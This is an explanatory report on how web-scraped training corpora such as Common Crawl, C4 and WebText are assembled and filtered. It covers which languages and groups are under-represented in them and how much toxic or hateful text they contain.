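# Under-represented groups and toxic text in web-scraped training data, and the social harms language models inherit from them

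## What is a web-scraped training corpus, and why do people worry about it?

A web-scraped training corpus is a very large collection of text that software has copied from public web pages. Developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, to estimate which words are likely to come next in a text. Young people, residents of rich countries and writers of English supply a disproportionate share of the corpus. Some of it is abusive, and some of the abuse targets groups who contribute little of the text. In the best-known statement of the resulting worry, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a model trained on this material will reproduce the outlook and prejudices of the people who write the most.

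### Pretraining

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, software feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token the author actually wrote slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which Baack (2024) calls "essentially a massive token prediction machine" in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. Nobody labels the passages as true or false, kind or cruel, so the model learns to predict a slur in a forum post in the same way as a definition in an encyclopaedia. In the second phase, post-training, developers use example conversations and people's ratings of answers to turn the base model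 into an assistant.

Pretraining needs so much text because most of what a model can learn from language is rare. Common grammar appears in any thousand pages, but a given chemical reaction or village may appear in only a handful of pages out of millions. By a widely used rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) applies this rule to small models, with 12 billion tokens for 0.6 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens for 2.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs two trillion tokens.

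Many developers use far more text than the rule calls for, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 850 per parameter, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion for a more recent model. Someone reading Olmo 3's text at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need more than 30,000 years to finish, so software makes nearly every decision about which text to include.

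### How a page gets into a corpus

Suppose a retired teacher blogs about employers who stopped replying once they saw a date of birth. Several programs process the post before any model trains on it, and most of these programs can discard it.

Before a blog post can enter a web archive, a crawler has to find it. Crawlers fetch some of the addresses in a database and record the links on each page for later visits. They give priority to well-linked sites, so a blog that few others link to may never be included. Site owners can also list off-limits pages in a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey. If the crawler does fetch the post, the archive stores the raw page, including its menus and cookie notice.

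Extraction software is then meant to keep only the main text. Common Crawl, the archive behind most open corpora, supplies text that has already been extracted, but developers often go back to the raw pages because that text still contains menu items and other leftovers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, did so in 2020, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which documents the making of a Turkish model, gives the same reason.

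Next, a small classifier guesses the language. Most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English, so the teacher's post would be dropped if it were in Welsh. Builders of corpora in other languages run the same check for a different language. *CORTEX* (2026) describes three passes: a fast filter over the whole archive, a more careful classifier on the remaining pages, and a quality score that marks down any page still in the wrong language. On a standard test, the second-pass classifier recognised 98.4% of the Chinese texts and all of the English ones.

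The post then goes through filters. A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, so the teacher's entire post could be dropped for quoting a former manager's obscene insult. Simple rules based on form are also used, and a common one keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. A quality filter may also score the page by how closely it resembles a reference collection that the developers consider good. EleutherAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) points out that EleutherAI then set the passing score to cut its Common Crawl text "to the size we needed", so the cutoff depended partly on how much text it wanted.

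Deduplication removes exact copies, which are easy to find, and near-copies, which need a method such as MinHash. MinHash reduces each page to a set of short fingerprints of its five-word sequences. *MoganBert-TR* uses 14 groups of eight fingerprints and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight agree in any group. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their combined sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when *s* is 0.5 and almost 100% when it is 0.9. Deduplication reduces a syndicated news story to one copy and keeps the teacher's post, which is original.

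In the last step, developers combine web text with other sources and decide how much of each the model will see. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. The developers used 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion tokens of filtered web text they had, but repeated much of the code and mathematics several times. *Olmo 3* describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion captured documents from 104 crawls and ends with 3.15 billion web documents in the mix, about one in eighty. Much of this reduction comes from removing repeat captures of the same pages, so the ratio overstates how much distinct writing is lost, but the model still trains on a selection made by rules that people chose.

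### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur whose advertising company Google had bought, founded Common Crawl in 2007 because he feared that Google's collection of web data would give it a monopoly on innovation. The non-profit has archived web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from the Elbaz family's foundation, according to Common Crawl. The archive holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the newest instalment, which contains 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, including 768 million pages at addresses the crawler had never visited.

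Language-model developers became the main users of Common Crawl only after 2020, when OpenAI drew more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens from it. Baack checked 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30, or 64%, had trained on a filtered version of it. The true share may be higher because several developers disclosed too little to tell.

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive. Its director told Baack in mid-2023 that a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in some country would want that material there, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". Staff manually remove only spam, which can trap the crawler in endless junk pages. The policy is reasonable for an archive, but it means that every developer who trains on the archive has to clean it. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021)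 still found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material after filtering. Since 2025, Common Crawl has published quality and topic labels from IBM alongside the pages, which make sorting easier but don't change the archive's contents.

Common Crawl's archive covers only part of the web, but people often mistake it for the whole. The organisation's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds to the confusion by offering researchers "a copy of the Internet" in one answer and calling the dataset "a sample of the web" in another. Its main crawl engineer told Baack that the idea of the archive containing the entire web was "absolutely not true". Large sites such as Facebook block the crawler, and publishers also want to be excluded. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common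 Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting publishers' work and delete what it had.

### The corpora that researchers study

Six corpora come up again and again in the research.

- WebText (OpenAI, 2019) holds the text of over eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to, 40 GB by the count in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026); OpenAI trained GPT-2 on it.
- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (Google, 2019), is a single Common Crawl snapshot after rule-based cleaning and a blocklist, about 745 GB.
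- The Pile (EleutherAI, 2020) joins filtered Common Crawl text to books, papers, code and other sources, 825 GiB or roughly 257 billion tokens.
- Dolma (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) is an open corpus that *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists at three trillion tokens; a later version, Dolma 3, went into Olmo 3.
- DCLM (DataComp for Language Models, 2024) is Common Crawl text that a trained classifier picked for quality, and it supplied 40% of the training mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*.
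- FineWeb (Hugging Face, 2024) is a heavily filtered Common Crawl corpus in English, with a multilingual sibling, FineWeb2.

WebText comes to about ten billion tokens, at the 0.24 tokens per byte that *What Survives a Loop?* assumes for prose. Olmo 3's mix is some 600 times larger, so findings about the older corpora may not carry over to the newer ones. C4 and the Pile were documented by their makers, but OpenAI disclosed nothing useful about GPT-4's pretraining text, nor did Meta about Llama 2's. Outsiders therefore have to audit open corpora as stand-ins for closed ones.

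### Toxic text, hate speech and under-representation

Toxic text is rude, abusive or hateful. In practice, a text usually counts as toxic if it scores above some threshold on a toxicity classifier, a program that predicts how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. The two only partly overlap. A restaurant review full of swearing is toxic but isn't hate speech, while a polite essay arguing that some ethnic group is unfit to vote is hate speech that a classifier might well miss.

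Whether a text counts as toxic also depends on who judges it. Bender and colleagues cite survey evidence that men and women differ significantly in how they judge online sexual harassment. For example, most women might flag a remark about a stranger's body that most men would let go. A classifier trained on the majority verdicts of a mostly male panel would then learn that the remark is acceptable. Adding raters from the same pool would make the verdict more stable but not more neutral.

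Under-representation means that a group's share of the text is well below its share of the relevant population. Surveys cited by Bender and colleagues found that women and girls make up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. That is roughly 18% to 30% of what their share would be if it matched their half of the population, though the surveys count editors and not the words they write. Whether a group is under-represented also depends on the population used for comparison. A language's share of a corpus can match its share of web pages but be far below its speakers' share of the world's population.

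Representational harm is harm caused by how a group is portrayed or left out. A model that keeps describing disabled people as pitiable causes this harm even if nobody loses a job, a loan or a service as a result.

### "Size doesn't guarantee diversity"

In 2021, Bender and colleagues argued that even a corpus of hundreds of gigabytes doesn't necessarily contain every point of view, because people drop out at each step between having something to say and appearing in a training set, and those who remain tend to hold the dominant view. Their argument combines several claims that different evidence can test.

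One concern is that internet access and use are uneven, so data from the internet over-represents younger people and those in developed countries. Researchers can settle this with population and usage statistics.

Not everyone who is online writes there, or stays. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and that 64% were between 18 and 29. The paper also cites ethnographic work documenting cases in which Twitter suspended the accounts of people who received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. A crawler may then miss people who leave for friendlier sites. Older adults, for example, write about age discrimination on blogs, many of which have few incoming links. The Reddit figures describe who chose the pages in WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and that other people mostly wrote. The corpus is therefore skewed toward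 what a largely young, male readership chose to link to, which is different from young men having written the text.

Bender and colleagues argue that filtering web text removes marginalised people's writing along with toxic text. C4's blocklist has about 400 entries, mostly related to sex, and includes words that gay men use about themselves. Bender and colleagues inferred the harm from the list and did not count the pages removed. They also wrote that what else GPT-3's quality filter had removed was unmeasured. Anyone with the unfiltered text can check for such losses by running a filter and examining what it removes.

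Another worry is encoded bias, the claim that trained models pick up the skew in their data. The paper cites a study in which BERT, an early Google model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and another in which models produced toxic sentences from harmless openings. The second study also traced 63,000 documents in GPT-2's training data to Reddit forums that the site had since banned, and 272,000 to unreliable news sites. Finding bad text in a corpus and bad associations in a model suggests that the text caused the associations, but doesn't prove it. Proving it would require changing the text, holding everything else fixed and training the model again.

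Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. Even if everyone had equal access to the internet, skewed filters would still produce a skewed corpus, and a skewed corpus might do little harm if post-training corrected for it. The paper's strongest claim is that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general populations of the United States and Britain. The paper infers this from the steps above and offers no measurement comparing the views in a corpus with those in a population, so this claim deserves less confidence than the ones it rests on.

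Social movements change how people talk. Black Lives Matter, for example, changed how Wikipedia covers police shootings. But a corpus is fixed on the day of its last crawl, so a model trained on it may keep using terms and framings that the people concerned have since rejected. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls this risk "value-lock".

Most of these problems don't depend on the size of the corpus. A small corpus drawn from the same websites through the same filters would be just as skewed, as with WebText, which is tiny by present standards. Size still matters in practice because nobody can read or describe a collection this big after it has been assembled. The paper therefore recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. Developers of large models have instead collected ever more text.

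### The kinds of harm

Later in 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area, which they called discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, has four parts and covers the harms that follow most directly from uneven and hateful training text. The other five deal mostly with leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, people's over-trust in chatbots, and effects on jobs and the environment.

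| Harm | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | A model links a religion with violence, or a tool built on it ranks equally good job applicants differently by gender |
| Exclusionary norms | A model defines a family as a married man and woman with children, and so treats other families as exceptions |
| Toxic language | A model produces insults, slurs or threats, sometimes without any prompting towards them |
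| Worse performance for some languages and groups | A model answers well in standard English and poorly in Amharic or in a regional dialect |

The causes differ from row to row. Toxic language comes mainly from text that is in the corpus, and worse performance mainly from text that is missing. Stereotypes and exclusionary norms can come from either. Deleting pages may therefore reduce toxic language but worsen performance, if those pages include much of what a small group has written.

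## Whose writing reaches the web, and whose does a crawler collect?

Much of the text missing from a training corpus is absent before any filtering begins. The people who might have written it are offline, are online but publish nothing, or publish on sites that a crawler skips or is not allowed to enter. These gaps affect different people and vary greatly in size.

### Access

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and 2 billion do not. Internet use differs most by income, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

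Other gaps are narrower. In towns and cities, 82% of people use the internet, compared with 63% in the countryside. The figure is 79% for men and 74% for women. It is 86% for people aged 15 to 24 and 74% for all other ages, but the second group includes small children, so its figure is a poor guide to how many pensioners are online.

Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. A 3G network or better reaches 97% of the world's population, so at most about 250 million of the 2 billion people offline are out of range. Cost is a more likely obstacle. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, against 1.2% worldwide. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Each mobile broadband subscription there uses about 3.4 gigabytes a month, against 20 in rich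 countries. Someone who rations data on a phone can still send messages, but probably won't keep a blog.

### Authorship

ITU counts everyone who uses the internet, including people who never publish anything there. This distinction matters most for women. If 74% of women and 79% of men are online, women make up about 48% of internet users. Yet in the surveys that Bender and colleagues cited in 2021, women and girls were at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Unequal access therefore lowers women's share by only about two percentage points from half, and the rest of the drop occurs among people who are already online. The surveys are several years old and the gap may have narrowed since, but it would have to be far smaller for access to be the main cause.

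Reddit's largely young, male users had an outsized influence on the early corpora because OpenAI built WebText from pages they linked to, treating a link as an easily collected sign that a person had found the page worth reading. A page in Yoruba could enter WebText only if a Reddit user who read Yoruba liked it enough to post the link and other users approved. OpenAI later used WebText as one of its examples of good writing when it trained GPT-3's quality filter, so these users' tastes also influenced whether the filter kept pages they had never seen.

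People who write online often don't use their first language. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the Philippine internet is mostly in English, which *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives as a reason models are trained on so little Tagalog. Most Punjabi speakers live in Pakistan, where schools and newspapers use Urdu and English. Punjabi accounted for 0.0074% of the pages in Common Crawl's September 2025 crawl and Welsh for 0.0094%, according to *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025). Punjabi has more than a hundred million speakers, while Welsh has fewer than one million but has a government that publishes in it.

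African languages are also under-represented on Wikipedia. Of its 341 active languages, 53 are African, but together they account for less than 5% of the articles, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), compared with 4.6% for German alone.

Web addresses give another rough measure. Common Crawl (2026) sorts pages by the last part of the address and, where it can, assigns them to a continent. African endings such as .ke and .za account for 0.61% of the pages it collected in 2026, Asian endings for 8.89% and European endings for 29.70%. Nearly half the pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no continent, so the African figure misses the many African businesses that use .com. Even among pages assigned to a continent, only 1.3% are African, though Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

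Lack of internet access alone can't explain a shortfall that large. If it were the only cause, and everyone online wrote the same amount, people in low-income countries would supply text at about two fifths of the world's average rate (32% of them are online, compared with 76% worldwide). Africa's share of the pages assigned to a continent is about a fourteenth of its share of the world's people, even though many African countries are not in the low-income group. The rest of the shortfall comes from differences in who publishes, who uses a national web address and which pages the crawler fetches, but these counts don't show how much each contributes.

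### Representation by language

Language is the easiest form of under-representation to measure, because software can guess the language of a page but not the age, sex or income of its author. One simple measure is a representation ratio:

representation ratio = a language's share of pages ÷ its speakers' share of the world's population

Burkert and colleagues list page shares by language from Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl next to speaker numbers from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages. Dividing a language's share of pages by its speakers' share of the world population gives a ratio, which is 1 when the language has pages in proportion to its speakers. English has about 1.5 billion speakers, including people who learned it as a second language, or 18.1% of a world population of 8.3 billion. It accounts for 41.06% of pages, so its ratio is about 2.3. Tamil has 85 million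 speakers, or 1.02% of the world population, and 0.049% of pages, so its ratio is 0.048. The ratio for Tagalog is 0.010.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of pages | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.5 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.009% | 0.049% | 5.4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 1.5% | 5.72% | 3.8 |
| English | 1,500 | 18.1% | 41.06% | 2.3 |
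| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 13.3% | 4.99% | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.02% | 0.049% | 0.048 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16% | 0.003% | 0.019 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.96% | 0.010% | 0.010 |

In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, about 900 million are in English and about 220,000 are in Tagalog, or one page for every 360 Tagalog speakers. Per speaker, English has almost 50 times as many pages as Tamil and about 220 times as many as Tagalog.

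Czech and Basque are far more over-represented in the table than English, and Basque has the same share of pages as Tamil with less than a hundredth of the speakers. Wealth and official support seem to matter more than the number of speakers. The ratio for English depends on who counts as a speaker, and it rises from 2.3 to nearly 9 if only the roughly 390 million native speakers are counted. That count leaves out a Dutch engineer who blogs in English, even though the engineer's posts are counted as English pages.

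Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with slightly different inputs in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In their figures, English accounts for 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers, which gives page-to-speaker ratios of 2.3 and 0.17. The page shares were similar in the July 2026 crawl, at 40.58% for English and 0.65% for Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

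The page counts depend on a language detector called CLD2, which can identify 160 languages. Sardinian and Buginese are not among them, so no page can be counted as either. Burkert and colleagues also warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. That could affect Tamil, though even a tenfold undercount would leave its ratio below 0.5. Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet, so its script can't explain its low share, but CLD2 may well label pages that mix Tagalog and English as English. Pages also vary in length, so a language with longer pages will have a larger share of the words than of the pages.

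These proportions matter to users because models tend to work poorly in small languages. In tests by Burkert and colleagues, the quality of translation into a language correlated closely with its share of Common Crawl.

### How much of the web is English?

Common Crawl's language shares measure what the crawler collected. To tell whether the crawler favours English, we also need to know how much of the web is in English, and the two best-known estimates differ widely.

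W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English on 15 August 2026. W3Techs surveys the technology behind websites, and journalists and researchers widely quote its language figures. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses, and puts English at nearly half of the addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have few addresses, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

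OBDILCI, an observatory that studies linguistic diversity on the internet, disagrees. Its *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) gives English only 20.08% of pages on the whole web and 21.77% of those on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI criticises earlier methods for ignoring sites that offer several languages. For example, a survey that records one language per site may count a hotel's site as English even if it also has French, German and Italian versions. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) presents MECILDI, a new detection program that accounts for multilingual sites.

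For popular sites, this difference in counting could explain the whole disagreement. By OBDILCI's figures, 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. In a sample of 1,000 such sites, the 663 with one language and the 337 averaging seven would have about 3,020 language versions. If half the single-language sites were in English and every multilingual site had an English version, a visitor could read English on two thirds of the sites, but English would account for only 22% of the versions, almost exactly what OBDILCI measured.

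The same calculation doesn't reconcile the figures for the web as a whole. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages each, so 1,000 sites have 1,600 language versions. If 20% of those versions are in English, at most 320 of the 1,000 sites, or 32%, have an English version. W3Techs reports English on 49.5% of sites. Either the two surveys cover different sets of sites or one of them is wrong.

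There are reasons to be careful with both sources. OBDILCI's tables mix measured figures with estimates, and W3Techs' figures show swings that are unlikely to reflect the web itself. *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) has English at 55.6% in 2015, 63.6% in 2022 and 49.3% in 2025. German fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and was back at 5.6% by 2025. A change in W3Techs' sample or method is a likelier cause than a real collapse and recovery in the number of German websites.

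How much the crawler contributes to the language imbalance depends on which estimate of the web is right. If OBDILCI is right about the whole web, Common Crawl roughly doubles the share of English and cuts Chinese from 19% to 5%. If W3Techs is closer, the crawler adds no tilt towards English, and the imbalance comes from what people and firms publish. OBDILCI gives Tagalog 0.76% of the web's pages, 76 times its share of Common Crawl, and 0.22% of pages on the most visited sites. But counting language versions gives full weight to translations, so a Tagalog version of an international shopping site raises the count without adding anything that a Filipino wanted to write. Common Crawl's own page shares are the safer guide to training data, since they describe the archive that developers start from.

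### The crawler's order of preference

Common Crawl knows of far more addresses than it can fetch in a month, so it must choose which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. It bases these choices largely on harmonic centrality, a score for how easily a reader could reach a site by following links from other sites.

The calculation starts from a map of the web in which every host (a site, roughly) is a point and every link is an arrow. For a given host *x*, one takes each other host *y* in turn and counts the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. Call that number *d*(*y*, *x*). A host that links straight to *x* is at distance 1 and contributes 1 to the score. A host at distance 2 contributes 1/2, one at distance 3 contributes 1/3, and a host from which no path leads to *x* contributes nothing. The score is the sum of these contributions:

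H(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*), over all hosts *y* other than *x*

Suppose two other blogs link to the retired teacher's blog about age discrimination, three hosts link to those two blogs, and six more link to those three. The teacher's score is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3, or 5.5. If all eleven hosts linked to the blog directly, it would score 11. A newspaper with thousands of direct links, some from sites that are themselves well linked, scores far higher. The formula doesn't include what a page says or who wrote it. But a site in a small language has fewer other sites that might link to it, and the sites of people who write mainly for one another tend to be several links away from everyone else's.

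In October 2026, Ostendorff, a researcher at Common Crawl's foundation, published *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, which tests how this ordering affects what a crawler collects. He took a random sample of Common Crawl's crawl from early 2024, about three million documents from 532,628 hosts, and simulated a crawler that could collect only a tenth of the documents. The crawler went through the hosts in a given order and took everything from each until it reached the limit. It collected documents from 422 top-level domains (the last part of an address, such as .com, .ke or .is) when the hosts were in random order, and from 223 when they were in order of harmonic centrality.

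Centrality order narrowed the range of places by nearly half, with only a small gain in quality. Ostendorff scored the documents with ten classifiers that developers use to choose training text. Depending on the classifier, centrality order collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as random order. A hypothetical crawler given each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

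Common Crawl doesn't fetch hosts strictly in order of centrality, so its actual losses may be smaller than in the simulation. Counting top-level domains is also crude, because one page from Iceland counts as much as a million. On the other hand, the sample includes only hosts that Common Crawl had already reached at least once, so sites it has never visited can't appear in either order.

Ostendorff also examined how much of each site the real crawler collects. Across 5.7 million hosts, he found almost no relation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and how good its pages were by one filter's standard (a correlation of −0.08). Assuming that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, he estimated that one crawl had left 58 million good pages unfetched at already known addresses. Addresses ending in .uk made up 23% of these pages, and much of the rest came from news publishers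 and scholarly archives, so they weren't mainly from neglected countries. But the filter's training text was English, so it is poor at finding good pages in Amharic.

Ostendorff proposes that a crawler should fetch three pages from each host, score them, and go deeper where the scores are high. In simulation, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per page fetched as taking the same small number from every host. It would also introduce the classifier's biases earlier, when pages are collected, as he acknowledges. A developer who regrets a filter can run a different one on the archive, but if the crawler passed over a site because three pages scored badly, the rest of that site won't be in the archive. Common Crawl has taken a small step in the other direction by asking volunteers for web addresses in neglected languages, and had added about 4,700 by September 2025.

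### Sites that refuse

Some writing is missing because its publisher has asked crawlers not to collect it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply C4 and other open corpora. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to restrict more than 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers don't read, forbade crawling for 45% of C4.

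Large and reputable websites are the most likely to restrict AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets and Political Biases* (2025) finds that about a quarter of the thousand most visited websites do so, compared with a tenth of the top million. Among news outlets, 34% block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text. That share is 55% for outlets with a record of accurate reporting and 58% for politically neutral ones, but only 4.1% for right-leaning ones. If crawlers obey these restrictions, the news they collect is more partisan and less accurate than the news as a whole, and it leans to the right.

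It is less certain how much this affects a model. The percentages are shares of outlets, and one large newspaper can publish more text than a hundred partisan sites. Robots.txt also applies only to future visits, so articles that Common Crawl collected in 2019 are still in its archive unless someone deletes them, as American publishers demanded in June 2026. An outlet that blocks only GPTBot still allows Common Crawl's crawler. Some developers pay publishers for articles they may no longer scrape, so small developers that can't afford such licences will probably have the most lopsided news in their training data.

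Refusal differs from the other losses because the people who refuse to be crawled are mostly well represented already. When a London newspaper chooses to block crawlers, its absence still changes what a model learns about everyone the newspaper covers, including people who publish nothing themselves.

### Machine-written pages

A growing share of the pages that crawlers collect contains text that a language model wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest crawl contain such text, up from almost none before 2022.

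Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share that is machine-written. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine-written pages, wrongly flags a fraction *a* of human-written ones, and flags a fraction *f* of all pages, the true share is (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*). For example, if a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones and flags 26% of a crawl, the formula gives a true share of 28%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model based on the same idea, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text. They used pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published chatbot text, to help estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing.

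Machine-written text is most common on pages written only in English. In August 2026, 32.8% of these pages contained some, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English and 20.2% of pages that mix English with another language. The gap between English-only pages and pages with no English has grown from under one percentage point in February 2023 to almost 16. The gap is almost the same between pages of similar length on similar kinds of site.

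Part of the excess English in the archive therefore did not come from English speakers. Among pages with enough text to test, 35.9% were only in English and 37.3% had no English at all. Removing pages that contain machine-written text leaves English-only pages at about 24% of the original total and pages without English at about 31%. But the estimate of machine-written text also includes text that a machine only edited. A Tamil shopkeeper who has a chatbot correct the English on her site is still its author in most senses that matter here.

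The figure for other languages is less reliable than the one for English. In a benchmark test, one of the two detectors caught only about 15% of machine-written text outside English, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English and relied on the other detector for everything else. They also pooled all other languages into one number. Machine-written text could make up far more than 17% of the pages in a language with few pages while barely changing the pooled number.

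Machine-written text is most common on the least connected sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, another score based on links. They found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least connected. The two least connected groups contain 99% of all domains, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and many personal sites. The teacher's blog would also be in these groups. A crawler that went deeper into them would reach more people who seldom appear in training data, but it would also collect many pages containing the output of earlier models.

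## How much hateful text is in the corpora, and whom does it target?

Estimates of how much of a web corpus is hateful range from about two pages in a thousand to more than one in six. The corpora differ, but most of the variation comes from how each study defines hateful text and from errors in its software. The lowest estimates come from studies that separate pages attacking a group from pages that report or discuss such attacks, and they are probably more accurate.

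### Toxic text in GPT-2's training data

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large audit of the text behind GPT-2. The researchers scored documents from WebText and OpenWebText, a public imitation of similar size, with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000) as toxic. When three of the researchers read 100 OpenWebText documents, their judgements agreed with the classifier's 88% of the time.

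WebText had twice the toxic share of its imitation, OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had left out links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Gehman and colleagues could trace sources only through OpenWebText, which comes with web addresses. At least 212,000 of its documents, about 3%, had been linked from communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (closed to casual visitors). Of these, the 63,000 that Bender and colleagues cited were also in WebText, including at least 40,000 linked from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. These counts don't measure hateful text directly, since a link posted in a racist forum may lead to an ordinary news report, but documents linked from such communities scored as more toxic than the rest.

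The same study measured toxicity in text that models generate without a prompt. Given only a start-of-text marker, GPT-2 and four other models each generated 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens. For every model, the most toxic passage in a batch of 100 scored above 0.5 on average. That score is high partly because it covers only the worst passage in each batch. In batches of 25, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage 33% of the time. If the passages are independent and each is toxic with probability *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.33, so *p* is about 1.6%, roughly the rate at which toxic documents occur in web text.

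The models produced toxic text more often when given a sentence to continue. Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 OpenWebText sentences in half and gave the models the first halves. In 25 tries per opening, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic openings and 87% of the toxic ones. Further training on toxic documents raised GPT-2's rate without a prompt from 33% to 93%, and further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 9%. This is good evidence that toxic training text causes toxic output.

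### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

Luccioni and Viviano randomly sampled 1% of the files from Common Crawl's late 2020 crawl. Filtering by language left 5.8 million pages, which they ran through three hate detectors.

DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages. HateSonar, a simpler statistical model trained on web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02%. The third method flagged the 6.38% of pages that contained at least three words or phrases from Hatebase, a list of hateful terms.

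The three detectors picked up different things, so their results don't confirm one another as much as they seem to. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list figure depends heavily on the cutoff. 17.78% of pages count as hateful if one listed term is enough, and 1.16% do if ten are needed.

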